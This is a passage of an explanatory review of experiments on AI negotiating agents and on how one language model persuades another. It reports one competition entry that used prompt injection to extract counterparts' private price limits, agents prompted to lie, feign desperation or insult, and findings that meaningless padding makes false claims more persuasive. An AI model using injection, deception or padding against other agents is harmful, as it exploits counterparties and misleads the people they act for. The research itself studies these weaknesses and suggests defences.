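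To separate the effects of these skills, an experiment has to change one and hold the others fixed. Researchers have done this for knowledge of the counterpart's priorities, which they can give to an agent directly. They have partly done it for trading and planning, by making agents go through extra steps before each message. They have only recorded how agents make opening offers and time their concessions, and the evidence on calculation is correlational. In all these experiments, the agents knew exactly what their own side wanted, unlike the agents in Anthropic's book market.

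### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a car sale contract with ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. For each negotiation, the researchers drew random weights for how much each term mattered to each side. An agent's score was the weighted sum of the terms, rescaled so that 0 was its walk-away point and 1 its ideal contract. Both agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

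In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice on how to exploit it, such as demanding something in return for whatever the other side badly needed. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
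|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. Judging by the reported standard errors, the buyer's gain is unlikely to be chance, but the seller's loss could be. The informed buyer's gain of 0.016 is too small to be meaningful. These results don't show that either side reliably benefited from knowing what the other wanted. In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016.

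These averages must leave out the failed negotiations, because the reported spread is too small to include so many zeros. If each failure counts as zero for both sides, the seller's average drops from about 0.39 to 0.31 when it has the list, and the buyer's barely changes. But the extra failures could also be due to chance, and they did not recur with DeepSeek-R1.

When both agents had the knowledge, it helped them create a little more value, raising their combined score from 1.096 to 1.148. It did not help the informed side claim value.

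One possible explanation is that the agents ignored the list. To check, the researchers had another language model read the reasoning that both agents wrote before each message and extract every statement about what the counterpart wanted. A statement counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important terms and got the direction right. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers' accuracy rose more slowly. In one case, the buyer's agent correctly named the seller's top three priorities (a high price, a sedan and annual servicing) before either side had made an offer.

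The informed agents did better than chance, but this mostly shows that they had read the list and kept it in mind. The uninformed agents also did better than chance using only the conversation, which is better evidence that models can infer preferences.

### Conceding without asking for anything back

An agent can know the other side's priorities and still fail to use them. Take the earlier example of a seller with a limit of 60 and a buyer with a limit of 100, where slow delivery saves the seller 30 and costs the buyer 10. Suppose the seller's agent has a list that marks price as critical to the buyer and delivery as flexible. It offers prompt delivery at 80, which gives each side a gain of 20. When the buyer's agent asks for a lower price, the seller's agent correctly notes that price matters most to the buyer and drops to 75. The buyer's agent asks again, and they close at 70. The buyer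 gains 30 and the seller 10.

The seller's agent used what it knew only to decide what to give away. It could have offered slow delivery at a price of 60. The buyer would still have gained 30, and the seller would have gained 30 instead of 10.

Cosentino and colleagues looked for this pattern with two measures, calculated each time an agent changed its offer. The first is how far the offer moves towards what the agent believes the counterpart wants:

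c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

The sum covers every term that the agent's reasoning mentions as a preference of the counterpart. Δ is the change in that term on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is +1 or −1, depending on whether the agent thinks the counterpart wants more or less of it. The second measure is the agent's own gain, an average over its K most important terms:

g = (1/K) × Σ sign(θ) × Δ

θ is the weight of a term in the agent's own score, so a change in the agent's favour counts as positive. Suppose the price scale in the example runs from 50 to 100, and the seller's two priorities are price and delivery. Lowering the price from 80 to 70 is a change of −0.2, so c is 0.2 and g is (−0.2 + 0)/2, or −0.1. If the seller's agent instead lowers the price from 80 to 60 and switches to slow delivery, c is 0.4 and g is (−0.4 + 1)/2, or 0.3.

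In the car negotiations, g was usually near zero or negative on turns when an agent made a concession. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. When the two sides wanted different options on terms such as the model or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who got their choice, within $1,000 on average.

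A negative g is weak evidence by itself, because g measures only changes since the last offer. A seller who opens with a high price and slow delivery, then lowers the price and holds firm on delivery, gets a negative g even though this is a sensible way to bargain. The final scores and the comparison between informed and uninformed agents are more convincing.

The set-up may also have made the agents more generous. An agent's walk-away point was the worst contract in its permitted range, so almost any deal was better than none, and the instructions stressed the importance of making a deal. The main model also came from the Qwen family, whose models conceded a lot when selling in Liang and Xu's tests. DeepSeek-R1's sellers also conceded a lot, but the experiment included no models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

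### Forcing a trade on every turn

The researchers then tried to force the missing trades by making both agents fill in a template before each message, with one term to concede, one to demand in return and a package combining the two. With the template, informed agents failed to reach a deal in 20% of negotiations, up from 13%.

The template did not make the contracts more efficient either. The researchers measured how far each deal was from the nearest contract in which neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Giving both agents the list had reduced the average distance from 0.084 to 0.053, and with the template added it was 0.058.

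In one negotiation, the buyer's agent offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller's agent replied that it would include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a reasonable trade, but the second reversed the increase in the allowance that the first had asked for.

Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents can't coordinate their trades over several turns. The template's failure makes it less likely that the agents only needed a reminder to ask for something in return. But the researchers never tested an agent that could plan ahead, so they are inferring that planning was the missing skill.

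### Opening offers and the timing of concessions

In 123 of the car negotiations, all for sedans, the final price closely followed the first price that either agent proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Psychologists call this influence of a first number anchoring. But the researchers did not set the first price, so the result doesn't show how much a seller would gain by opening higher.

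Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, measured the whole path of offers and compared models with people. They fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer in round x, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The curve describes a negotiator who stays near one price, shifts, and settles near another. The shift covers a distance of 2b and has its midpoint at d, while a sets its speed and c its timing. Older research used a curve with a single shape parameter, which can describe someone who concedes early or late, but not someone who holds firm, gives way in the middle and then holds firm again.

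Shah and colleagues calculate two numbers from the curve. Burstiness is the product of a and b after rescaling, and stands for the fastest rate of concession. The Concession-Rigidity Index is 1 − 1.32/(|a| × T), where T is the number of rounds and 1.32/|a| is how many rounds the main shift takes. In a negotiation of six rounds, an a of 1 means that the shift takes 1.3 rounds, for an index of 0.78. With an a of 0.3, it takes 4.4 rounds and the index is 0.27. (The derivation in the paper contains a slip, since the condition it states would give 1.76 instead of 1.32. But 1.32 is the right number for the distance between the curve's two sharpest bends.)

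The people in the comparison had negotiated over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. Shah and colleagues gave similar instructions to four small OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) and had each play both sides 100 times. The median price among people was $230,000, midway between those limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500.

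People tended to make their concessions in a short burst. On an index of how concentrated concessions were, they scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers. The models scored similarly as sellers (0.56 to 0.74) but much lower as buyers (0.008 to 0.39). A low score can mean that an agent concedes steadily or that it hardly moves at all. The second explanation better fits GPT-4.1-mini, the lowest-scoring buyer, because it paid $225,000, the best price possible. Shah and colleagues instead interpret its score as a sign of over-compliance.

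The sellers bargained badly. With three of the four models, they often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. Buyers' agents in the consumer-goods experiment similarly revealed their budgets.

The results on anchoring are also hard to interpret. Shah and colleagues describe d as a negotiator's opening offer, but among people it was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If those were typical opening offers, buyers would have started by offering more than sellers were asking. d makes more sense as the middle of the path. On that reading, model buyers kept their offers around the seller's minimum and people kept theirs around the midpoint, but we can infer little from d about how either opened. The negotiations also lasted only five or six rounds on average, which is very little data for fitting a curve with four parameters.

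The researchers then varied bargaining power across six scenarios by giving one or both sides a better or worse outside option and more or less time pressure. When GPT-4o-mini had details about the house and the neighbourhood, it settled at a median of $225,000 in all six. With the same details, o4-mini settled at $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the buyer was strong, although a stronger seller would be expected to get the higher price.

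Shah and colleagues contrast this with people, who adapt to their bargaining position, but they report prices for these scenarios only from models. Their results conflict with those of Liang and Xu, whose agents responded strongly to how patient each side was. Liang and Xu used newer and larger models, which may explain the difference. Shah and colleagues also claim that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is not enough to support this.

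### GPT-5 against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapted several role-play cases from MBA negotiation courses into a benchmark for language models. (This team, based mainly at Yale, is not the one that ran the consumer-goods experiment.) Each side gets private instructions, the two exchange messages for up to six rounds, and software converts the final contract into a payoff for each.

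Some of the cases are only about price, such as the sale of a small apartment building or an urgent job clearing storm debris. Others involve several issues. In one, a company and a marketing executive negotiate over salary, signing bonus, start date, location, remote work and holidays. In another, an inventor licenses a compound to a firm that is less optimistic about regulatory approval. If the inventor puts the chance of approval at 60% and the firm puts it at 20%, a $10 million bonus payable on approval has an expected value of $6 million to the inventor and an expected cost of $2 million to the firm. Both can therefore gain by replacing part of the upfront payment with a bonus.

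MBA students who had just finished a negotiation course played two of the cases against GPT-5. In the property sale, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus on average over 68 negotiations. In the executive hire, it got 46.2% over 40 negotiations, which was not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.27).

This could mean that GPT-5 is better at holding out on price than at trading one issue against another. But the students had received extra coaching on multi-issue negotiations just before the hiring case. They also always played the seller in the property sale, so a case that favoured buyers would have produced the same result.

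Matches between models are better evidence that these are separate skills. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of 13 models in the executive hire and 11th in haggling over the debris job. These rankings reflect only overall results, so they don't show what Opus did well in the first case or badly in the second.

### The scaffold that helped weaker models

Zhu, Cui and colleagues came closer to isolating a skill by adding a scaffold, a set of steps that an agent must complete before it sends a message. The agent first updates its private notes on the offers so far, where the other side resisted or gave way, and what the other side seems to value. It then uses these notes to write a plan for the round, with a goal, tactics and a draft offer.

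They tested the scaffold on the hiring of a short-term consultant, a case with six issues. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself, so the result measures how much value the two created together. For comparison, 23 pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the largest possible surplus on average. Some of the models' results, also as a percentage of that maximum, were:

| Model | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
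|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| Grok-3 | 85.4 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 86.0 |

Models that did badly without the scaffold improved by about ten points, and those that already did well hardly changed. This is partly a ceiling effect, because GPT-5 had only four points left to gain. But GPT-5 also recovered a smaller share of the surplus it had been missing. It recovered a quarter, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while Grok-3 recovered about three quarters and Opus 4.5 about half.

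Because each model writes its own notes and plans, the scaffold gives it no new information about the other side. The weaker models must already have been able to understand the case and recognise a good trade. Without the scaffold, they seem not to have routinely kept track of the negotiation or planned from what they had learned. The stronger models probably do both without being prompted.

The researchers also tested the notes alone to find out which step mattered. The notes produced a significant improvement in 3 of 12 models, compared with 6 for the full scaffold. For Grok-3 and Opus 4.5, the notes made little difference until the planning step was added. This fits the car negotiations, where agents knew the other side's priorities but did not turn that knowledge into an advantage.

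It may also explain why the template failed in those negotiations. The template prompted for one trade at a time, while the scaffold carries the previous plan and the other side's best offer into each round. But the two experiments used different models and cases, and Zhu, Cui and colleagues did not test planning without notes. The scaffold also makes an agent write more before each message, although extra reasoning alone did not reliably help in Zhang and colleagues' games.

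The scaffold did not suit every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved significantly with the notes alone but not with both steps. In matches against other models, its arithmetic accuracy in cases with several issues also fell from 80.0% to 56.8% with the full scaffold. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that the extra text may overload weaker models.

### Does arithmetic matter?

Calculating what a seven-term contract is worth to each side takes some arithmetic, and models differ widely in how often they get it right. In the PieArena cases with several issues, GPT-5.2 was correct 100% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%, compared with 15.3% for Grok-3 and 5.4% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-5.2 ranked 11th in the executive hire, while Grok-3 came third when all the models had the scaffold.

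Zhu, Cui and colleagues also analysed 3,270 deals and found that agents that calculated more accurately than their opponents did not get a larger share of the surplus. This test is weaker than it looks because accuracy varies mostly between models, and the analysis controls for which models were playing. It also excludes deals that left either side no better off than walking away, where a miscalculation would do the most damage.

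Arithmetic may matter for those excluded deals. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3 and ERNIE 4.5 were the only models that calculated correctly less than half the time. They were also the only ones for which more than 1% of deals were worse than walking away, at between 2% and 5%. With only 13 models, this could have other causes, but it suggests that good arithmetic does more to prevent bad contracts than to win better ones. Arithmetic is also the easiest of the six skills to add to an agent, because ordinary software can calculate a contract's value and give it to the agent.

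## Do an agent's tone, instructions and tactics matter?

A firm that uses an AI agent usually can't change the model's skills, but it can tell the agent how to behave. The largest test of such instructions is an international competition run from MIT, in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that did the bargaining. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), a preprint later published in the journal PNAS in 2026, describes the competition.

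In the preliminary round, 254 people each wrote a prompt, a set of instructions for an agent. They practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted a prompt for a negotiation they had not seen, the sale of a used table. After learning how their agents had done, they could revise their prompts for the final, which 197 people entered. The finalists' agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role. There were 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds.

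All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers told the model to forget everything it knew about negotiation because, in pilot tests, this instruction made it follow the entrants' prompts more closely. All the agents used the same model and faced the same opponents, so the differences between them came from their prompts.

Some agents did much better than others. In the chair negotiation, the seller could get $40 for the chair from a furniture store and the buyer could get a similar one for $120, so they had a surplus of $80 to divide. The worst agent gained an average of $9.80 per negotiation and the best $49.13, counting failed negotiations as zero. Most agents' averages were much closer together, with a standard deviation of $4.59.

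### Scoring warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and colleagues focused on two traits from research on human negotiators: warmth, which means being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs, and dominance, which means being firm and pushing for one's own interests. An agent can have both. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on each trait, and one of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts as a check. Their scores agreed well (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

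An entry called Mr. Nice Guy scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. The Art of the Deal, prompted to lie and manipulate to win, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. Therapist 2.0 scored 95 and 85, because its prompt combined active listening with extreme opening offers. Loser, whose entire prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible", scored 0 on both.

The scores cover more than tone. The definition given to GPT-4.5 counted advice on opening offers and outside options as dominance, so a high score may partly reflect good bargaining technique.

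The 157 people who entered both rounds wrote colder and more dominant prompts, on average, after the feedback, even though warmer agents had earned more in the preliminary round and dominance had made no clear difference.

### More deals on slightly worse terms

The researchers estimated how an agent's results changed with each trait while holding the other constant. Converted to a difference of 50 points on the 100-point scale, their estimates are:

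| Agent's own gain | 50 points more warmth | 50 points more dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Used table, per negotiation | +$6 | no clear effect |
| Used table, per deal | −$6 | no clear effect |
| Chair, per negotiation | +$3 | +$3 |
| Chair, per deal | no clear effect | +$4 |
| Employment, per negotiation | +112 points | no clear effect |
| Employment, per deal | −33 points | +28 points |
| Rental, per negotiation | +226 points | no clear effect |
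| Rental, per deal | −90 points | no clear effect |

Warm agents earned more per negotiation because they failed less often. Agents reached a deal in 75% of negotiations over the table, 68% over the chair, 69% over employment and 63% over the rental. An extra 50 points of warmth went with a deal rate about 10 percentage points higher for the chair and employment, and about 12 percentage points higher for the rental. In the rental negotiation, each side got 500 points if it failed and about 2,700 if it ended in a deal, so one extra deal more than made up for losing 90 points on each of 20 others.

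Vaccaro and colleagues also report that warm agents created more value. With 50 more points of warmth, the two sides' combined score was 338 points higher in the employment negotiation and 522 points higher in the rental. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth made no clear difference to the combined score, so the gain came from reaching deals more often rather than from finding better trades between issues.

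Nearly all of the spread in value creation between agents generally also comes from how often they reached a deal. An employment deal was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, and a failure was worth 1,000. Deal rates among the entries ranged from 44% to 84%, which on those figures would produce averages of about 2,450 and 3,760. The actual lowest and highest averages for value creation were 2,457 and 3,772. The researchers, however, treat this spread as evidence of how much skill at trading between issues matters.

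After each negotiation, the counterpart rated the fairness of the process, the relationship and the outcome in a questionnaire. Average ratings in the four scenarios ranged from 4.4 to 5.1. When an agent scored 50 points higher on warmth, its counterpart's rating tended to be between a quarter and half a point higher. Among completed deals the difference was at most 0.02, so the ratings, too, mostly reflected whether the two sides had reached a deal.

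### What dominance gained

Dominant agents did slightly better in two of the four scenarios. They gained $4 more on a completed chair sale, which is 5% of the surplus, and 28 more points in the employment negotiation, which is a little over 1% of what an agent earned from a typical deal. The combined value of their deals was lower in the employment and rental negotiations, but by less than half a percent.

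Dominance had no statistically significant effect on whether the agents reached a deal in any of the four scenarios. This finding fits poorly with MIT Sloan's presentation of the results, which ran under a headline about AI refusing to tolerate ruthless negotiators. MIT Sloan's main example is an agent called The Art of the Deal, which did badly because other agents kept walking away. That agent had no warmth at all, which may explain its failures better than its dominance does.

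Its tone may not have mattered much either. In the one negotiation by this agent that the researchers print, it was selling the chair and sneered at the buyer's offers. The buyer's agent offered $125 and then $120, and even the lower bid would have given the seller the whole surplus. The Art of the Deal refused to go below $140, so the buyer's agent left to buy the similar chair at the store for $120. A polite seller that held out for $140 would have lost the sale too.

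### Why warm agents agree more often

One explanation is that language models have learned from human writing to respond to friendliness as people do. Jared Curhan, an MIT professor who worked on the study, leans toward this view. He told MIT Sloan that to succeed against an AI agent "you may still need to act like a human". Another is that a prompt asking for kindness makes an agent accept terms a colder agent would refuse, which could happen even if the other side did not respond to its tone.

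The second explanation fits Mr. Nice Guy's printed negotiation well. As the seller, it suggested $100 for the chair. The buyer's agent, apparently confused, asked for a price closer to the store's $120, but Mr. Nice Guy lowered its price to $90. It then went to $85 and accepted $80 as a "gesture of goodwill".

The lower gains per deal also suggest that warm agents make concessions, but don't prove it. Warm agents might reach deals in some difficult negotiations where cold agents would fail. If those deals were on poor terms, they would lower the warm agents' average gain per deal even if they conceded nothing extra in the easy negotiations.

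An agent's warmth helped its counterpart more than it helped the agent itself. In the rental negotiation, an agent earned about 228 points more if it was 50 points warmer, but 325 points more if its counterpart was 50 points warmer. The pattern was the same in the other three scenarios. Warmth helped both sides by making negotiations less likely to fail.

After a deal, the models' ratings of friendly counterparts differed by only 0.02 from their ratings of others, which counts against the idea that they responded to friendliness. But ratings of completed deals varied so little that the questionnaire may have been too insensitive to detect a response. In a separate check, Vaccaro and colleagues had a model read transcripts of negotiations that people had taken part in and guess how those people had rated them. The guesses correlated with the real ratings at 0.58, so a model can estimate how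 people felt, perhaps largely from the terms they got. This doesn't show that kind words change what a model will accept. Testing that would require keeping the offers fixed and changing only the wording around them.

Whichever explanation is right, warmth helps most where negotiations often fail and failure is expensive. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, agents agreed 98.9% of the time, so warmth could prevent almost no failures. Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) also had AI systems play suppliers and retailers in *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior*, and found them more willing than people to close a deal. Where no worthwhile deal exists, as in some of the consumer-goods negotiations, an agent that is more eager to agree costs its principal money.

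### What the competition can establish

Each agent faced the same opponents in both roles, so lucky pairings can't explain the results. The competition is strong evidence that the prompt affects how well an agent does, but weaker evidence about which part of the prompt is responsible, because entrants wrote their own prompts.

People who ask for warmth may write better prompts in other ways. Therapist 2.0's prompt, for example, told the agent to build rapport, but also to keep its limit secret and to check before each offer whether a higher or lower price was better for it. That last instruction helps a model that can lose track of which side it is on. Loser counts as a cold agent but did badly because its prompt told it to, which makes coldness look worse than it is. The researchers asked entrants about their experience with negotiation and AI, but their main estimates don't adjust for either.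 A cleaner test would add a request for warmth to a random half of the prompts and leave them otherwise unchanged.

The agents also had no memory of earlier negotiations. When a company deals with the same suppliers every month, its warmth might earn goodwill, or the suppliers might learn to take advantage of it.

### Tactics for use against machines

The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to write a long analysis before negotiating. It listed its goals in order of importance, considered what the other side might want, and set an opening position, a plan for concessions and a limit, all hidden from its counterpart. It earned the most points, came second in counterparts' ratings and third in value created. In one chair sale, it set a minimum of $100, far above the store's $40 minimum, and sold at that price, which gave it $60 of the $80 surplus.

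This is ordinary advice for human negotiators, but MIT Sloan notes that AI agents can apply it more consistently than people, over hundreds or thousands of negotiations. NegoMate's success also fits the PieArena results, in which several models improved when they had to take notes and plan before each message. But NegoMate is a single entry, and its prompt differed from the others in many ways besides the planning.

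Another successful entry used prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as an instruction although the sender has no authority over it. The entry used it to make its counterparts reveal their private limits, and ranked second among all agents in value claimed. In one chair sale, it learned that the buyer would pay up to $120 and took the entire surplus. The tactic has no real human equivalent. MIT Sloan points out that a person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate.

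The same entry was in the bottom 12% for counterparts' ratings, which kept it from winning overall. Vaccaro and colleagues compare this to the damage that exploitative tactics do to human relationships. Since the ratings depended heavily on reaching a deal, a simpler explanation is that the agent often failed to reach one. A principal who cares only about money might accept that trade-off, so low ratings from other machines are a weak deterrent.

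The competition tested the tactic only against GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may resist it better. But agents in the consumer-goods and house-sale experiments revealed their limits without being attacked. A safer arrangement would keep the true limit out of the agent's instructions and give it only to the software that checks each offer.

### Pretending to be desperate

Before the competition, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had studied personas and ploys in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, which introduced NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for language models. In one game, a seller whose item cost 40 units of an invented currency bargained with a buyer willing to pay up to 60. In another, two agents had to agree on how to split $100, or both would get nothing. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, all long obsolete.

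An agent that pretended to be desperate improved its payoff by 20% against GPT-4. As a buyer, it pleaded that its funds were very limited and that a price of 45 would mean the world to it. Agents told to be "cunning and sly" insulted the other side instead, which also raised their win rate. However, the win rate counts only games with an exchange, so an agent can look successful even if its insults often end the negotiation.

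The researchers assigned the personas here, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the competition. But a persona changes an agent's offers as well as its tone. The desperate buyer in the example offered 45, and the cunning one opened at 10.

Two of the games suggest that the model may have been conceding to any reply other than acceptance, rather than to emotional content in particular. In one, an agent offered half of the $100, the cunning agent mocked the offer, and the first agent raised it to $60. In the other, GPT-4 also offered half, and GPT-3.5 replied with a nonsensical proposal that both sides pay $50. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake but still raised its offer to $60, the same increase that followed the insult.

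The nearest later test of such ploys is The Art of the Deal, an agent prompted to invent deadlines and exaggerate competition. It struggled to claim value because of its high failure rate, according to MIT Sloan. That doesn't overturn the earlier result, since a threat can drive a counterpart away where a plea would not. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a research contest for negotiating software, tests deception more directly by scoring agents separately on the deal they get and on how well they mislead their opponent. The separate scores make it possible to see whether successful deception leads to better deals.

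### Why instructions mattered less in the employee markets

In Project Deal and Project Swap, Anthropic found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. The competition used only one model, so it could not have found a difference between models, even though its results seem to show the opposite. Anthropic compared its best and smallest models at the time, a gap large enough to make the effect of instructions look minor.

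The instructions also varied more in the competition. Its prompts ranged from hundreds of words of strategy to a five-word request to lose, while Project Swap compared two reasonable sets of instructions. In Project Deal, employees were selling things to colleagues and probably had little desire to lie about deadlines.

Project Deal was also too small to detect effects of the size the competition found. In the chair sale, 50 more points of dominance were worth 5% of the surplus. If the surplus on a typical item in Project Deal was as large as its average price of about $20, the same effect would be $1, which Anthropic's estimates couldn't distinguish from zero. Prices also can't show the main advantage of warmth, which is reaching more deals, because a failed negotiation has no price.

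The results are therefore compatible, but they don't show whether a firm should spend its effort on a better model or a better prompt. Rerunning the competition's 197 prompts on both a weak and a strong model would allow a direct comparison. The strong model might narrow the gap between prompts, since it could plan without being told to, or widen it by carrying out a good strategy more skilfully.

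## What makes one AI agent change another's answer?

A language model that argues for a wrong answer often persuades another model to adopt it. Its success depends partly on the quality of the argument, but also on the length of the message and on whether the listening model reasons before it replies. In groups, agents often switch to the most popular answer without anyone arguing for it. Most experiments in this area test whether the listener's answer changes, and don't involve money or deals.

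### Measuring persuasion and resistance

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a persuader's success as the share of cases in which the listener ends up giving the persuader's answer. The listener's resistance is one minus that share, so a persuader that succeeds in 31 cases out of 100 faces a resistance of 69%. Both numbers describe a specific pair of models, because the same listener may resist one persuader more than another.

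Neither number shows whether the listener was right to change its answer. Suppose a listener answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. A second agent then argues against every answer. It offers the correct answer to the 30 questions the listener got wrong, and a false answer to the 70 it got right. Three listeners might respond like this:

| | Good listener | Poor listener | Stubborn listener |
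|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections accepted, out of 30 | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| False claims accepted, out of 70 | 7 | 28 | 0 |
| Resistance | 69% | 69% | 100% |
| Right answers at the end | 87 | 45 | 70 |

The good and the poor listener have the same resistance to false claims, but the good listener ends up with almost twice as many right answers. The stubborn listener has perfect resistance and still does worse than the good one. A useful test therefore reports both how often a model accepts corrections (80% for the good listener) and how often it accepts false claims (10%). Most of the experiments below measure only how models respond to false claims, so the stubborn listener would rank first on them.

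### What happens when the persuader shows its reasoning

In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025, since expanded), Zhao, Li and colleagues had seven models try to persuade one another in pairs. They ran three of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, both with and without a reasoning phase, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The other four were OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so there were ten versions in all.

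For factual questions, the researchers used MMLU, a test of almost 10,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They kept only the questions the listener had answered correctly. They gave the persuader a false answer and told it to assume the answer was true and convince others of it. The listener then read the persuader's message and answered again. For opinions, the researchers used 1,000 debatable claims that a listener could support, oppose or be neutral about. The persuader tried to move the listener by one step, for example from support to neutral.

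One question was which animals' influenza viruses had caused most pandemics, with pigs, wild birds, bats and humans as the options. The persuader argued that the answer was humans, because a virus has to adapt to humans before it can cause a pandemic. The listener repeated this point in its own reasoning and switched to humans. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address which animals' viruses had caused most pandemics.

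Weaker models gave in more often, while the persuader's ability made much less difference. Models also changed their opinions more readily than their factual answers. The largest effect came from sending the persuader's reasoning along with its argument, which raised reasoning models' success at persuading others on factual questions by an average of 21 percentage points.

The persuader's reasoning had to be visible to help. When the persuader reasoned without showing its reasoning, success fell by 8.7 points for Gemini and 2.4 for Qwen3, but rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning may introduce conflicting content into the message. A model that reasons about the question may find that the answer it has to defend is false.

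Reasoning also protected listeners. It reduced their acceptance of false answers by 3.4 points on average when the persuader hid its notes, and by 10.4 points when it showed them. However, listeners without a reasoning phase had to reply with a single letter, so they had no room to check the argument. The difference may be due more to the harm of answering instantly than to the benefits of any special training. Ordinary models became slightly more resistant when the researchers told them to think step by step.

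The evidence that reasoning protects a model's opinions is weaker. In a follow-up, the researchers measured how far a listener moved towards the persuader's position on a five-point scale. When Qwen2.5-7B was the persuader, Hunyuan moved 53% of the possible distance with reasoning and 87% without it. But with the other three persuaders, reasoning changed this by at most four percentage points.

### Padding works almost as well as argument

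To find out why visible reasoning was so persuasive, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text and left the argument itself unchanged. Hunyuan-7B was the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B the listener:

| Added to the argument | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3 |
| Hunyuan's own reasoning | 65.8 |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3 |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6 |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9 |
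| Gemini's reasoning on the same question | 32.4 |

Meaningless padding produced more than four fifths of the gain that came from real reasoning, and repeating the conclusion did better than reasoning. This is length bias, a tendency to accept a longer message more readily whatever the extra text contains. The success rate rose from 47.0% with 20 tokens of padding to 67.8% with 1,000 (a token is a word or a piece of a word).

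Repetition matters less than it appears to in the table. In another test, the researchers fixed the added text at 362 tokens, the average length of Hunyuan's reasoning, and varied how often the conclusion appeared among the padding. The success rate was about 73% whether the conclusion appeared once or ten times. In a long message, one extra statement of the conclusion seems to be enough.

The low figure for Gemini's reasoning shows that the listener did not ignore content altogether. Zhao and colleagues think it suggests that flawed or contradictory reasoning is less persuasive. Gemini, a more capable model, may also have noted that the answer was wrong, which would have given the listener a good reason to reject it.

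The researchers also looked at Qwen2.5-7B's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to what the model writes next. In the final layer, a token in the conclusion received about 20 times as much weight as one in the explanation. When the researchers hid the conclusion, the listener no longer gave in. They acknowledge this is weak evidence, because hiding the conclusion can also remove the answer the listener was supposed to adopt.

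These measurements come from one pair of small models, so the exact percentages will not apply to other agents. If stronger agents have a similar bias, a seller's agent could make a claim about a rival offer more believable just by writing more. A buyer's agent could defend itself by asking for evidence it can check, which padding would not provide.

Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler defence, instructing listeners to identify misleading or irrelevant statements in the message, explain why these should not affect the answer, and rely on their own knowledge. This made several models harder to mislead. But the researchers concede that the instruction could also make a model reject useful corrections, and an experiment with only false claims can't measure how often that happens.

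### Flattery fails and fluency helps

Ju and colleagues tested persuasion techniques from psychology with GPT-4o and three small open models. One model tried to convince another of false alternatives to 1,919 facts, for example that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris instead of Munich. Without guidance on how to persuade, even the best persuader rarely succeeded more than half the time.

The researchers then instructed the persuader to use one of eleven strategies, with each model arguing against a copy of itself. Some of the success rates for the three open models, in percent, were:

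| Strategy | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 44.4 | 68.1 |
| Fluency (text that is easy to take in) | 40.8 | 53.2 | 76.1 |
| Scarcity | 41.6 | 46.1 | 69.3 |
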